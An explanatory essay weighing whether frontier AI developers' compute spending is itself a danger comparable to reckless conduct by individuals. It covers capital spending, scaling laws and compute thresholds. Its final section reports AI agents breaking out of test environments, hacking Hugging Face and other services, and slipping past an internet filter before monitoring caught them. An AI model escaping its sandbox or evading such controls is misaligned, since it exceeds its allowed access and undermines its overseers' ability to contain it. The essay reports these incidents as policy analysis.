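# Is the largest AI developers' spending on compute a safety concern comparable to dangerous conduct by individuals?

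## The claim and the spending it concerns

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Only a handful exist, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. In 2026 the largest technology companies, which include both developers and their suppliers, expect to spend more than $700 billion on data centres, chips and other lasting equipment, and they have signed contracts worth trillions more. Some of the people in charge also believe that the technology could kill a very large number of people. The claim based on these two facts is that the spending is itself a source of danger, and that the law should treat it much as it treats an individual who endangers others.

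The claim's appeal comes from a comparison with criminal law. A person who knowingly exposes strangers to a risk of death, for instance by driving drunk, can go to jail even if nobody is hurt, but a company whose chief executive says AI could cause a catastrophe is allowed to buy as much computing power as it can finance.

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a Form S-1, the document that a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. In it, the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic also told investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys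 humanity at between 10% and 25%. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, one of the company's safety researchers, gives a probability above 10% that AI kills humanity within a decade.

In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages of risk factors in the company's 335-page prospectus, but companies list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the length proves little. Commentators also disagree about whether AI companies understate or exaggerate the danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic plays down the danger in the prospectus to sound like a normal company. In *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, Ahmed (2026) suspects that AI firms in general invoke unproven extinction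 warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. The disagreement bears on the comparison with individuals because recklessness in criminal law means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An executive who exaggerates the danger for advantage is not consciously disregarding it, but one who sincerely puts it at 10% to 25% is harder to clear of recklessness.

### What the money buys

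Compute is the industry's word for the computing power used to train and run AI systems, and by extension for the chips and data centres that supply it. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. To get the size of a job, multiply:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second that each chip sustains × seconds of running time

A hundred thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second will perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in ninety days. A richer company can increase that total by buying more chips, buying faster ones, or running them longer.

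Training builds a model by adjusting an enormous set of internal numbers until the model does well on its examples. Inference is running the finished model, for customers or for the company's own work. Many of the same chips can do either job, so an outsider who knows what a data centre cost does not know how much of it will be used to build more powerful models and how much to answer customers' questions. Anthropic tells investors that its compute is for research, model development, customer demand and internal use of Claude.

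News reports about AI spending cite several kinds of sums, which people often confuse. Capital expenditure is what a company spends in a given period on lasting assets. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest went to data centres, which have useful lives of seven to forty years.

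*Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) describes a purchase commitment as a signed promise to pay for equipment that the seller has not yet delivered. The sum stays off the buyer's balance sheet until delivery, and the big buyers do not all count it the same way. Leases work similarly before they begin.

Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana shows how much a spending figure depends on what is counted. Meta is building the site and will use it, but funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own most of it. The joint venture raised about $27 billion by selling bonds, according to 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单”* (2026), which relays an analysis by *The Wall Street Journal*. Meta plans to rent the site from 2029, for four years at first, with options to extend to twenty. If it leaves early, it must compensate the bondholders for possible losses, but it considers that unlikely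 and so does not record the liability. It does disclose an initial lease commitment of about $12.3 billion, though this will not appear on its balance sheet until the rent starts.

An announced plan is weaker than either of these. It may be a forecast to shareholders or an executive's remark, and the company can drop it without paying anyone.

### The figures in late 2026

Annual spending is the most reliable of the numbers. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) puts the combined third-quarter capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion, 84% above the same quarter a year earlier. For 2026, Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. The total is $720–740 billion, the range EconoTimes also reports in *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026).

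The total does not measure frontier AI spending. Amazon says most of its share is for AWS, its cloud business, which leaves a good deal for its other businesses. Cloud businesses also serve customers who have nothing to do with AI. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its figure may not match the calendar year.

Multi-year commitments are several times larger. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) cites a Bloomberg count showing that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have together promised more than $3 trillion, $1.3 trillion of it for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Alphabet alone accounts for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its total a year earlier. It reported $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that have not begun. Meta accounts for over $800 billion, almost half of it for data-centre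 leases that have not started, some payable over thirty years. That leaves roughly $1.3 trillion for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle combined.

Bloomberg's reporters warn against comparing the companies' figures closely, because Meta's includes consumer hardware and Alphabet's and Amazon's include content licences. In August, *The Wall Street Journal* also arrived at a total of about $3 trillion, but for nine companies, including SpaceX and the chip designers Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD. The two totals overlap heavily, so adding them would count many commitments twice. The *Journal* compared its total with the nine companies' capital expenditure over the previous year, which was about $600 billion. At that rate, the signed commitments equal about five years of spending.

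Anthropic's numbers are the most detailed because going public forced it to publish them. On 2 November 2026 it amended its filing to disclose $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, "substantially all of which is related to compute and infrastructure" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A further amendment on 10 November raised the sum to $900.9 billion. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest spread from 2031 to 2045 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*).

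The $895.4 billion includes spending that Anthropic is not firmly bound to make, and it leaves out other contracts that could add to the total. About $213.8 billion of it is for arrangements that come with termination rights or with conditions that the parties must meet before they begin, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic also estimates that contracts without fixed dollar amounts could cost it a further $150–175 billion. Some of the long contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning that the company owes the money even if it doesn't use the capacity.

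Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier and about 47% higher than in the previous quarter. Four quarters at that level would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due over the coming year, so the company is counting on growth. Amodei has said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

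Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, along with $2 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, suggests that the high price of short-term compute helps explain why the company wants to lock in capacity for so long. The net loss of $23.3 billion is less alarming than it sounds, because most of it was an accounting charge that arose when the company's convertible notes became more valuable.

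Figures for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, are harder to establish because they have come out through the press. Augment Pulse, a newsletter, cites a report by *The Information* that put first-quarter revenue at about $5.7 billion. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That is an executive's round number from a year ago, so it is not comparable to Anthropic's contracts.

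SpaceX has its own AI unit and also rents out data centres to a rival, Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes an agreement under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two clusters until May 2029. Either side can cancel on ninety days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to less than $4 billion at any given time. The $720–740 billion total excludes SpaceX's own spending on AI.

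Anthropic has promised Google's cloud business about $121.3 billion. Google must buy or lease machines to honour the deal, and these count towards its own capital expenditure and commitments. Adding the two companies' figures together could therefore count one data centre twice, which is another reason not to sum figures across companies.

Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely spend a combined trillion dollars that year, though no contract backs that figure.

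### Three versions of the claim

The sentence "this spending is dangerous" can express at least three claims, one about measurement, one about causes and one about wrongful conduct. A person can hold any of them without the others.

Spending as a sign:

1. The more compute a developer uses to build and run its models, the more capable they tend to be.
2. The more capable a model is, the more harm it could do, unless safeguards improve as fast.
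3. A company's spending tracks the compute that it devotes to frontier models.
4. So an outsider can judge from a company's spending how dangerous its systems are likely to be.

The argument uses spending as an indicator and doesn't claim that it causes harm, so the indicator has to be accurate. The totals above mix different items, which already casts some doubt on premise 3.

Spending as a cause:

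1. The spending gives a developer capacity that it needs to build dangerous systems, or it creates debts and contracts that push the developer to build and release them sooner.
2. If the company had spent less, such systems would have arrived later or with better safeguards, and competitors would not have made up the difference.
3. Later or more careful development would make a catastrophe less likely.
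4. So the spending raises the probability of catastrophe.

Here the weight rests on premise 2, which compares the actual world with one where the company held back. No filing can settle that.

Spending as a wrong:

1. A person who knowingly exposes others to a substantial and unjustified risk of death does wrong, and the law may punish that person even if no harm follows.
2. A frontier developer that spends on this scale knowingly exposes the public to a substantial risk of death.
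3. The expected benefits do not justify the risk, and the people exposed to it have not agreed to bear it.
4. No difference between the company and the individual, such as the number of later decisions that stand between a purchase and a disaster, is enough to defeat the comparison.
5. So the law should treat the spending as endangerment.

Spending can be a sign of danger while hardly causing it, so one version of the claim can be true when another is false. If the supply of advanced chips were fixed for two years and every chip one company declined went to a rival, a huge order would still identify the company likely to build the most capable model, but cancelling the order would leave the total danger about the same.

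Take-or-pay contracts might also create danger by pushing a company to release models before its safety staff had finished testing them. Even then, ranking companies by spending could mislead. The biggest spender might put most of its money into serving customers with older models, while a rival that spent less but had better methods built the more dangerous system.

Both versions can be true when no one has done anything wrong. A government that builds more roads can use the kilometres built to forecast additional crash deaths, and the building contributes to those deaths. Few people call the transport minister reckless. Road users gain from the roads, and voters have some say over them.

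The hardest combination is spending that is wrong even though it is neither a sign nor a cause of danger. Suppose two developers are each certain that the other will build the same dangerous system if they stop. Neither one's spending changes the outcome, because the other's would be enough. Yet each goes ahead knowing the danger, and courts do not generally accept "someone else would have done it" as an excuse. If any frontier project at all is an unjustified risk, the size of the budget may not matter either. This version still depends on facts about AI, because there has to be a real danger from somewhere.

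### Who argues for which part

Writers who treat spending as a sign of risk usually do so in passing. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, remarks that this arms race cannot be measured in warheads and uses the amount of capital to indicate its scale. Legislators who attach duties to large training runs apply the idea more carefully, measuring FLOP instead of dollars.

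The causal version has more advocates, but they disagree about the mechanism. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, believes that the heads of the main companies would each like to disarm. He told the news agency AFP that they cannot do it alone because competitors would overtake them and their investors would remove them. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus in a similar way. By his account, the company plans to have AI speed up its own development, says that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this, and will slow down only if the whole industry does. In its November amendment, Anthropic told investors that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, which supports his reading at least on the speed-up.

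Schneier and Sanders also blame market incentives in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that these incentives captured OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders had set out to be more responsible than Google or Meta. They would put the companies under public ownership and limit training resources according to cost and public benefit. But they regard artificial general intelligence as a fanciful goal and doubt that the companies will ever make money. They object more to waste and private control than to the risk of extinction. Central bankers who warn about AI debt are concerned with financial harm.

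Anthropic argues that the causation runs the other way. Its founders told prospective shareholders that they started the company in large part to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a charter that commits the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. If a careful developer at the frontier makes everyone safer, its compute may lower the risk. This is a serious reply to the causal version, but it depends on the developer being more careful than whoever would replace it, and Anthropic is hardly a neutral judge of that.

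Russell comes closest to calling the conduct wrong. He says companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", which is close to a textbook example of recklessness. But he accuses the governments that allow it of "total dereliction of duty", and he objects to the race as a whole, whatever it costs. The California nonprofits that sued five groups of developers in November 2026 likewise want a court to bar more capable systems, which is different from limiting spending.

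None of these people argues both that the size of the compute budgets creates a danger and that this danger is comparable to individual crime. Anyone defending the whole claim has to combine arguments from writers who disagree with one another, and make the comparison with individual offenders largely without their help.

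## Spending as a measure of how dangerous an AI system may be

The most modest version of the claim treats spending only as a sign of danger. An outsider who judges danger from a budget has to assume that more money buys more computation, that more computation lowers a model's prediction error, that lower error makes the model more capable, and that a more capable model is more hazardous. All four assumptions are roughly true, but factors other than money also affect the result at each step.

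### From dollars to FLOP

The price of computing depends on a chip's rent and on how much useful work the chip does:

FLOP per dollar = useful operations per second × 3,600 ÷ rent per hour

A chip's rated speed overstates how much useful work it does. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older chip rated at 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week if it ran at full speed throughout. In a real training run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and 40% of the rated speed is a good result.

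Suppose a newer chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A dollar then buys about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and 10²⁶ FLOP, a common legal threshold for large training runs, costs about $140 million. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, the cost is about $210 million. With a faster chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second and rents for $4 an hour, it is about $110 million. Because rents vary with the chip and the length of the contract, spending gives only an estimate of the FLOP, usually to within a factor of two or three.

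How a company divides its compute matters more. At the $2 rent, the $1.25 billion that Anthropic pays SpaceX each month would buy about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for nine training runs at the legal threshold. But some of that capacity goes to customers and to the many small experiments that precede a large training run. If a company spends $20 billion on compute in a year and puts 2% of it into training its next model, the model gets about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If it puts in 20% of the same total, the model gets ten times as much.

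Capital expenditure can also point to the wrong company. Anthropic rents most of its capacity, so the chips that train Claude appear in other companies' capital budgets.

### From FLOP to prediction error

Developers start building a language model by pretraining it, which means training it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that they score the predictions by looking up the probability the model gave to each token that came next, taking the negative natural logarithm, and averaging the results. This average is called the model's loss, or log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

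A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to the resources used in training. In its simplest form, with C for training compute and k for a constant, it is:

loss = k × C^(−0.05)

The exponent is close to the one in an influential 2020 paper co-written by Jared Kaplan, who is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Using ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so a developer that spends ten times as much lowers the loss by about 11%. A hundredfold increase lowers it by 21%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. More careful versions of the law add a constant for the part of text that no model could predict, which makes the gains even smaller as the loss approaches that constant.

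But small changes in loss can matter a lot. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5 on a test set drawn from its own code. The table uses figures relayed by overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from the formulas above, whose exponent of 0.05 may not be exactly right for OpenAI's data.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token | Compute needed if nothing else changed (GPT-4 = 1) |
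|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | 1 |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% | 37 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | 190–340 |

By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Using 37 times as much compute, about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would cost about $1 billion at the $2 rental rate, which is a small part of what the largest developers spend in a year.

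OpenAI's progress in pretraining was uneven, so steady growth in compute does not explain it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the 13 published losses and was written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year since 2010. With an exponent of 0.05, that growth would lower a loss of 0.9 by about 0.06 a year. OpenAI's progress was much slower than this for three years and then much faster.

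A forum user, gw (2026), offers a mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, which argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing capacity it had been unable to exploit. If so, spending was still an early sign of what was coming, but nobody could have used it to predict when.

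Another possibility is that AI itself has made research more productive. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The public cannot check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered most to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the estimate is right, outsiders should not dismiss what a developer spends on running finished models, because some of those models are being used to develop the next one.

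The sevenfold figure may also be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes the test set is small. He also notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some earlier progress and exaggerated the later acceleration.

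Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOP instead of dates, which would show how much of the improvement came from compute. Without such a chart, outsiders have to estimate the contribution of better methods from their own experiments.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model design and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Over the period, better data made compute 12 times as productive, and better designs made it 3.7 times as productive. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made compute roughly 44 times as productive, which is nearly a doubling every year. A developer using 2025 data and designs could match the 2019 result with about a fortieth of the compute.

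Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, one ten-millionth of the legal threshold of 10²⁶. Patel and Han think careful data selection may matter less for big models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. They also argue that better designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, by keeping them from breaking down or running out of memory. Better methods therefore make old capabilities cheaper, but they also give a company with an enormous budget more ways to use it. The same number of FLOP yields more capability each year, but the richest developers can still stay ahead if their methods are as good as everyone else's.

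### From prediction error to capability

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues for loss as a measure of progress. He believes that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining, and he wants developers to compare their losses and base shared safety standards on them. OpenAI's record gives him some support, since its model with a loss of 0.76 could do mathematics far beyond GPT-4. But the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A regulator who knew that a model's loss would fall to 0.70 next year still wouldn't know what it could do.

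Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Developers now train their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens the behavior that earned a good score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but cites this omission as a drawback of using it to set limits.

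Pretraining loss can miss large gains in capability, as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 show. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the two models had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The scores appear to be on the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests and puts Claude Sonnet 3.5 (2024) at about 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at about 150. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 was thus about as large as the gain from one generation of models to the next. Mowshowitz finds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason.

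Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which takes compute every time someone uses them. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws aimed at large pretraining runs would miss this kind of progress. He also thought that pretraining might be reaching its limits, which OpenAI's losses in 2026 have since contradicted. His warning about the laws still holds, because a developer can now make a model more capable by pretraining it longer, giving it more reinforcement learning, or letting it think for longer. Total spending covers all three, so in this respect it is a better measure than training FLOP. However, it also includes the compute used to answer many harmless requests, such as those for recipes.

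Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well different curves predict later results on four measures of capability. On three of them, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. Those three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth, which allowed models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

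METR's time horizons are the best-known evidence that AI capability keeps growing. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a large set of tasks, most of them in software. It then has an AI model attempt the tasks and fits a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. For the best models in March 2025, it was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

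Spending and time horizons both rose over the same period, as the claim implies, but time horizons rose much faster. They doubled every 3.6 months, which amounts to tenfold growth in a year, while capital expenditure at the four big technology companies grew by 84% in a year. A forecast of time horizons based on the growth of spending would have correctly predicted an increase but greatly underestimated its size.

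Time horizons may also overstate what models can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google, using a stricter standard of 80% success. Naam extrapolates from capability scores to a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. This is 133 times the figure for OpenAI's internal work (about twelve minutes) and 177 times the figure for Google's (about nine minutes). METR did not test the 26.7-hour horizon directly, though, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Naam also has little data on Anthropic, whose models may be further ahead. METR's own results suggest a gap too. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff considered none of the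 tests useful, although the newest models came closer than those of a year ago.

The ranking of companies supports the claim more firmly. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all have access to enormous amounts of compute. No company with a small budget has overtaken them. Amazon and Meta also spend enormous amounts, but their models are not as strong. A huge budget seems necessary to build the best model at any given time, but it is not sufficient.

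Heavy spending is not necessary for building last year's best model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected the historical prices of running models on standard tests. It reports that much of the progress on the hardest tests required more expensive models, while better algorithms have reduced the cost of running a model of a given ability. A smaller company can also train its model on the answers of a more expensive one, or download a model that its developer has released. Spending is therefore a better guide to where a capability will first appear than to who will have it two years later. The first appearance matters most for dangers that one company's most advanced system might pose, but the spread of a capability may matter more for misuse by criminals. A list of large spenders will not include the people who eventually misuse a cheap copy.

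### From capability to hazard

Heim and Koessler observe that more capable models can do more harm, partly because many abilities, such as finding flaws in software, have both good and bad uses, and partly because people use capable models more widely and rely on them more, so a failure has larger consequences. Neither reason makes danger proportional to capability. A model that excels at translation is less worrying than an equally expensive one that excels at breaking into computers. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with a lot of compute may pose little danger and that some trained with much less could be very dangerous.

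The uneven progress of recent models makes this problem worse. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result, and it is easier to check whether an intruder has got into a system than whether a research plan is wise. A model could therefore become dangerous at hacking while remaining mediocre at much ordinary professional work, and an average score would hide the difference.

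How dangerous a model is also depends on its safeguards and who controls it. Suppose a developer keeps a model behind filters, with staff who watch for misuse and can shut it down, while thieves have a copy that they have trained to stop refusing dangerous requests. Both copies took the same compute to train and can do the same things, but the stolen one is far more dangerous.

Some spending reduces danger. A developer that runs a second model to monitor the first, or spends months testing a system before release, needs more chips than one that does neither. If two companies build equally capable models and one spends more on compute because it tests more thoroughly, an outsider who equates spending with danger will wrongly rank that company as the more dangerous. A capital budget also doesn't show how much of the development work AI does or whether people are getting better at monitoring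 it, two things that Lorica thinks deserve at least as much attention from observers as the usual measures of performance.

### Compute as a first filter

Scholars have debated a narrower question, whether regulators should use training compute to decide which models need attention. In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds based on it could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, but they defend a limited use of it, in which a large training run obliges a developer to notify the government and test the model. The tests then help decide which safeguards the model needs.

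Their reasons are mainly practical. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, when no one can yet test what the model will do. The calculation takes little work, and the company that supplies the chips can verify it without learning trade secrets. The threshold is hard to cheat because a developer that cuts its compute to stay under it will usually end up with a weaker model. Small companies are also unaffected because they cannot afford large training runs. Heim and Koessler concede that direct tests of capability track risk more closely, as does "effective compute", which adjusts the number of FLOP for better methods, but both are much harder to measure.

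Two parts of their argument are outdated. They recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because later stages usually used about 1% as much, even though techniques applied after pretraining could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A filter that ignores those stages now misses most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. They also expected the relationship between compute and risk to shift gradually. OpenAI's losses changed direction within a few months in 2026, and a regulator that reviewed its threshold every two years could have missed the change entirely.

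These developments support Hooker's argument, but they weaken the threshold less as a filter than as a measure of risk. By the outside estimate, GPT-4 was already above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so it would have brought OpenAI to a regulator's attention. The regulator could then have asked about o3 without having foreseen how reinforcement learning would improve it. The filter fails when a company that has never made a large training run builds something dangerous, which becomes more likely at any fixed threshold as methods improve. Lowering the threshold would catch more such companies, but also many harmless ones, particularly as 10²⁶ FLOP may already cost less than $150 million.

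Some of METR's staff would prefer to track loss. One of them, quoted by Mowshowitz, considers it much better than compute alone because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which a measure of compute misses. But different companies' losses are hard to compare because each company divides text into tokens differently and uses its own test data. An outsider also has to trust the company's measurement or gain access to the model. According to Lorica, Anthropic is also concerned that a limit on loss might push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

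### What a regulator can learn from a spending figure

Spending figures are most useful for ruling companies out. A company with $5 million for compute can buy about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at $2 per GPU-hour, a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4, so it is very unlikely to be pretraining the world's most capable model from scratch, though it could still adapt a model someone else trained. A company with several billion dollars can afford to train a frontier model, so a regulator has good reason to ask whether it is doing so.

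Comparisons among the largest spenders are much less informative. If one developer puts 50% more compute into pretraining than another and their methods are equally good, its loss would be only 2% lower under the scaling law. At the pace of improvement in Patel and Han's experiments, a rival could cancel that advantage with methods about eight months ahead. The regulator could not see those methods in either company's accounts and would also have to guess how much of each budget went to training. Companies whose budgets differ a hundredfold are easier to tell apart, because few differences in method are large enough to offset such a gap.

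To judge how dangerous a particular system is, a regulator needs to know how much compute went into each stage of its training, how it performed on tests for specific dangerous abilities, and whether there is evidence that its safeguards work. Most of this information is internal to the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their pretraining losses voluntarily, but Anthropic kept much of METR's evidence secret. A regulator can cite a company's large budget to justify demanding the rest, but cannot use the budget as a substitute for that information.

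## Spending as a cause of risk: commitments, competition and debt

A large budget can be a sign that a developer is dangerous without being the cause. To argue that spending itself raises the risk, one has to explain why the same technology would do less harm if companies had less money at stake. There are four plausible reasons: companies may release models early to meet contractual commitments, feel obliged to match their rivals' purchases, pass losses on to lenders if they fail, and gain political influence through their size.

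### Commitments and the pressure to release

A take-or-pay contract makes compute a fixed cost. If the contract has no exit clause, the company must pay whether or not it has a new model to sell. Anthropic's commitments for the year after 30 September 2026 average $5.9 billion a month. If a delay held its quarterly revenue at $17 billion when it would otherwise have grown by another 47%, Anthropic would take in $8 billion less that quarter and owe its suppliers just as much as without the delay. A company that rented its chips by the month could reduce its costs by renting fewer.

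But a company without any commitments would also want the $8 billion. Payments owed regardless of the release date are not in themselves a reason to release a model sooner. The contracts change the decision mainly when the company might run out of cash. A delay could then bankrupt it, while much of the harm from a rushed release would fall on other people, and shareholders who already expect to lose everything have little to lose by taking the risk. If this is how the pressure works, the companies to worry about are those closest to insolvency, which need not be the biggest spenders. Alphabet has promised more than $1 trillion, but it can pay from its advertising profits. Anthropic and OpenAI have no such business, so it matters that Anthropic says it plans around a low-growth forecast.

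Former employees have described commercial pressure. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the company had come to prioritize products over safety and that his team had struggled to get enough compute. His account supports the idea that the desire for revenue makes developers less cautious, but he left before OpenAI signed most of its giant contracts, so those contracts cannot explain what he saw.

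OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is a better test of the contracts. In July its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety rules, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It halted part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold after that.

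On 20 September, another agent found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within fifteen minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI abandoned that training run and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to the dates in its *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause, it postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had become more persistent in completing its tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". On 23 October, OpenAI announced that training had resumed and said it had tightened security and barred internet access,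 according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

A company with enormous commitments can therefore stop, which refutes the strongest form of the argument but not a weaker one. The September pause lasted only eleven days, and ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for software developers kept running. Compute was also so scarce that earlier that month OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to save capacity for existing ones, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI could have used some of the chips it took off training to serve paying customers, so the pause may have wasted little of what it had contracted to buy. A halt that lasted a year, or that took existing products off the market, would be a much harder test.

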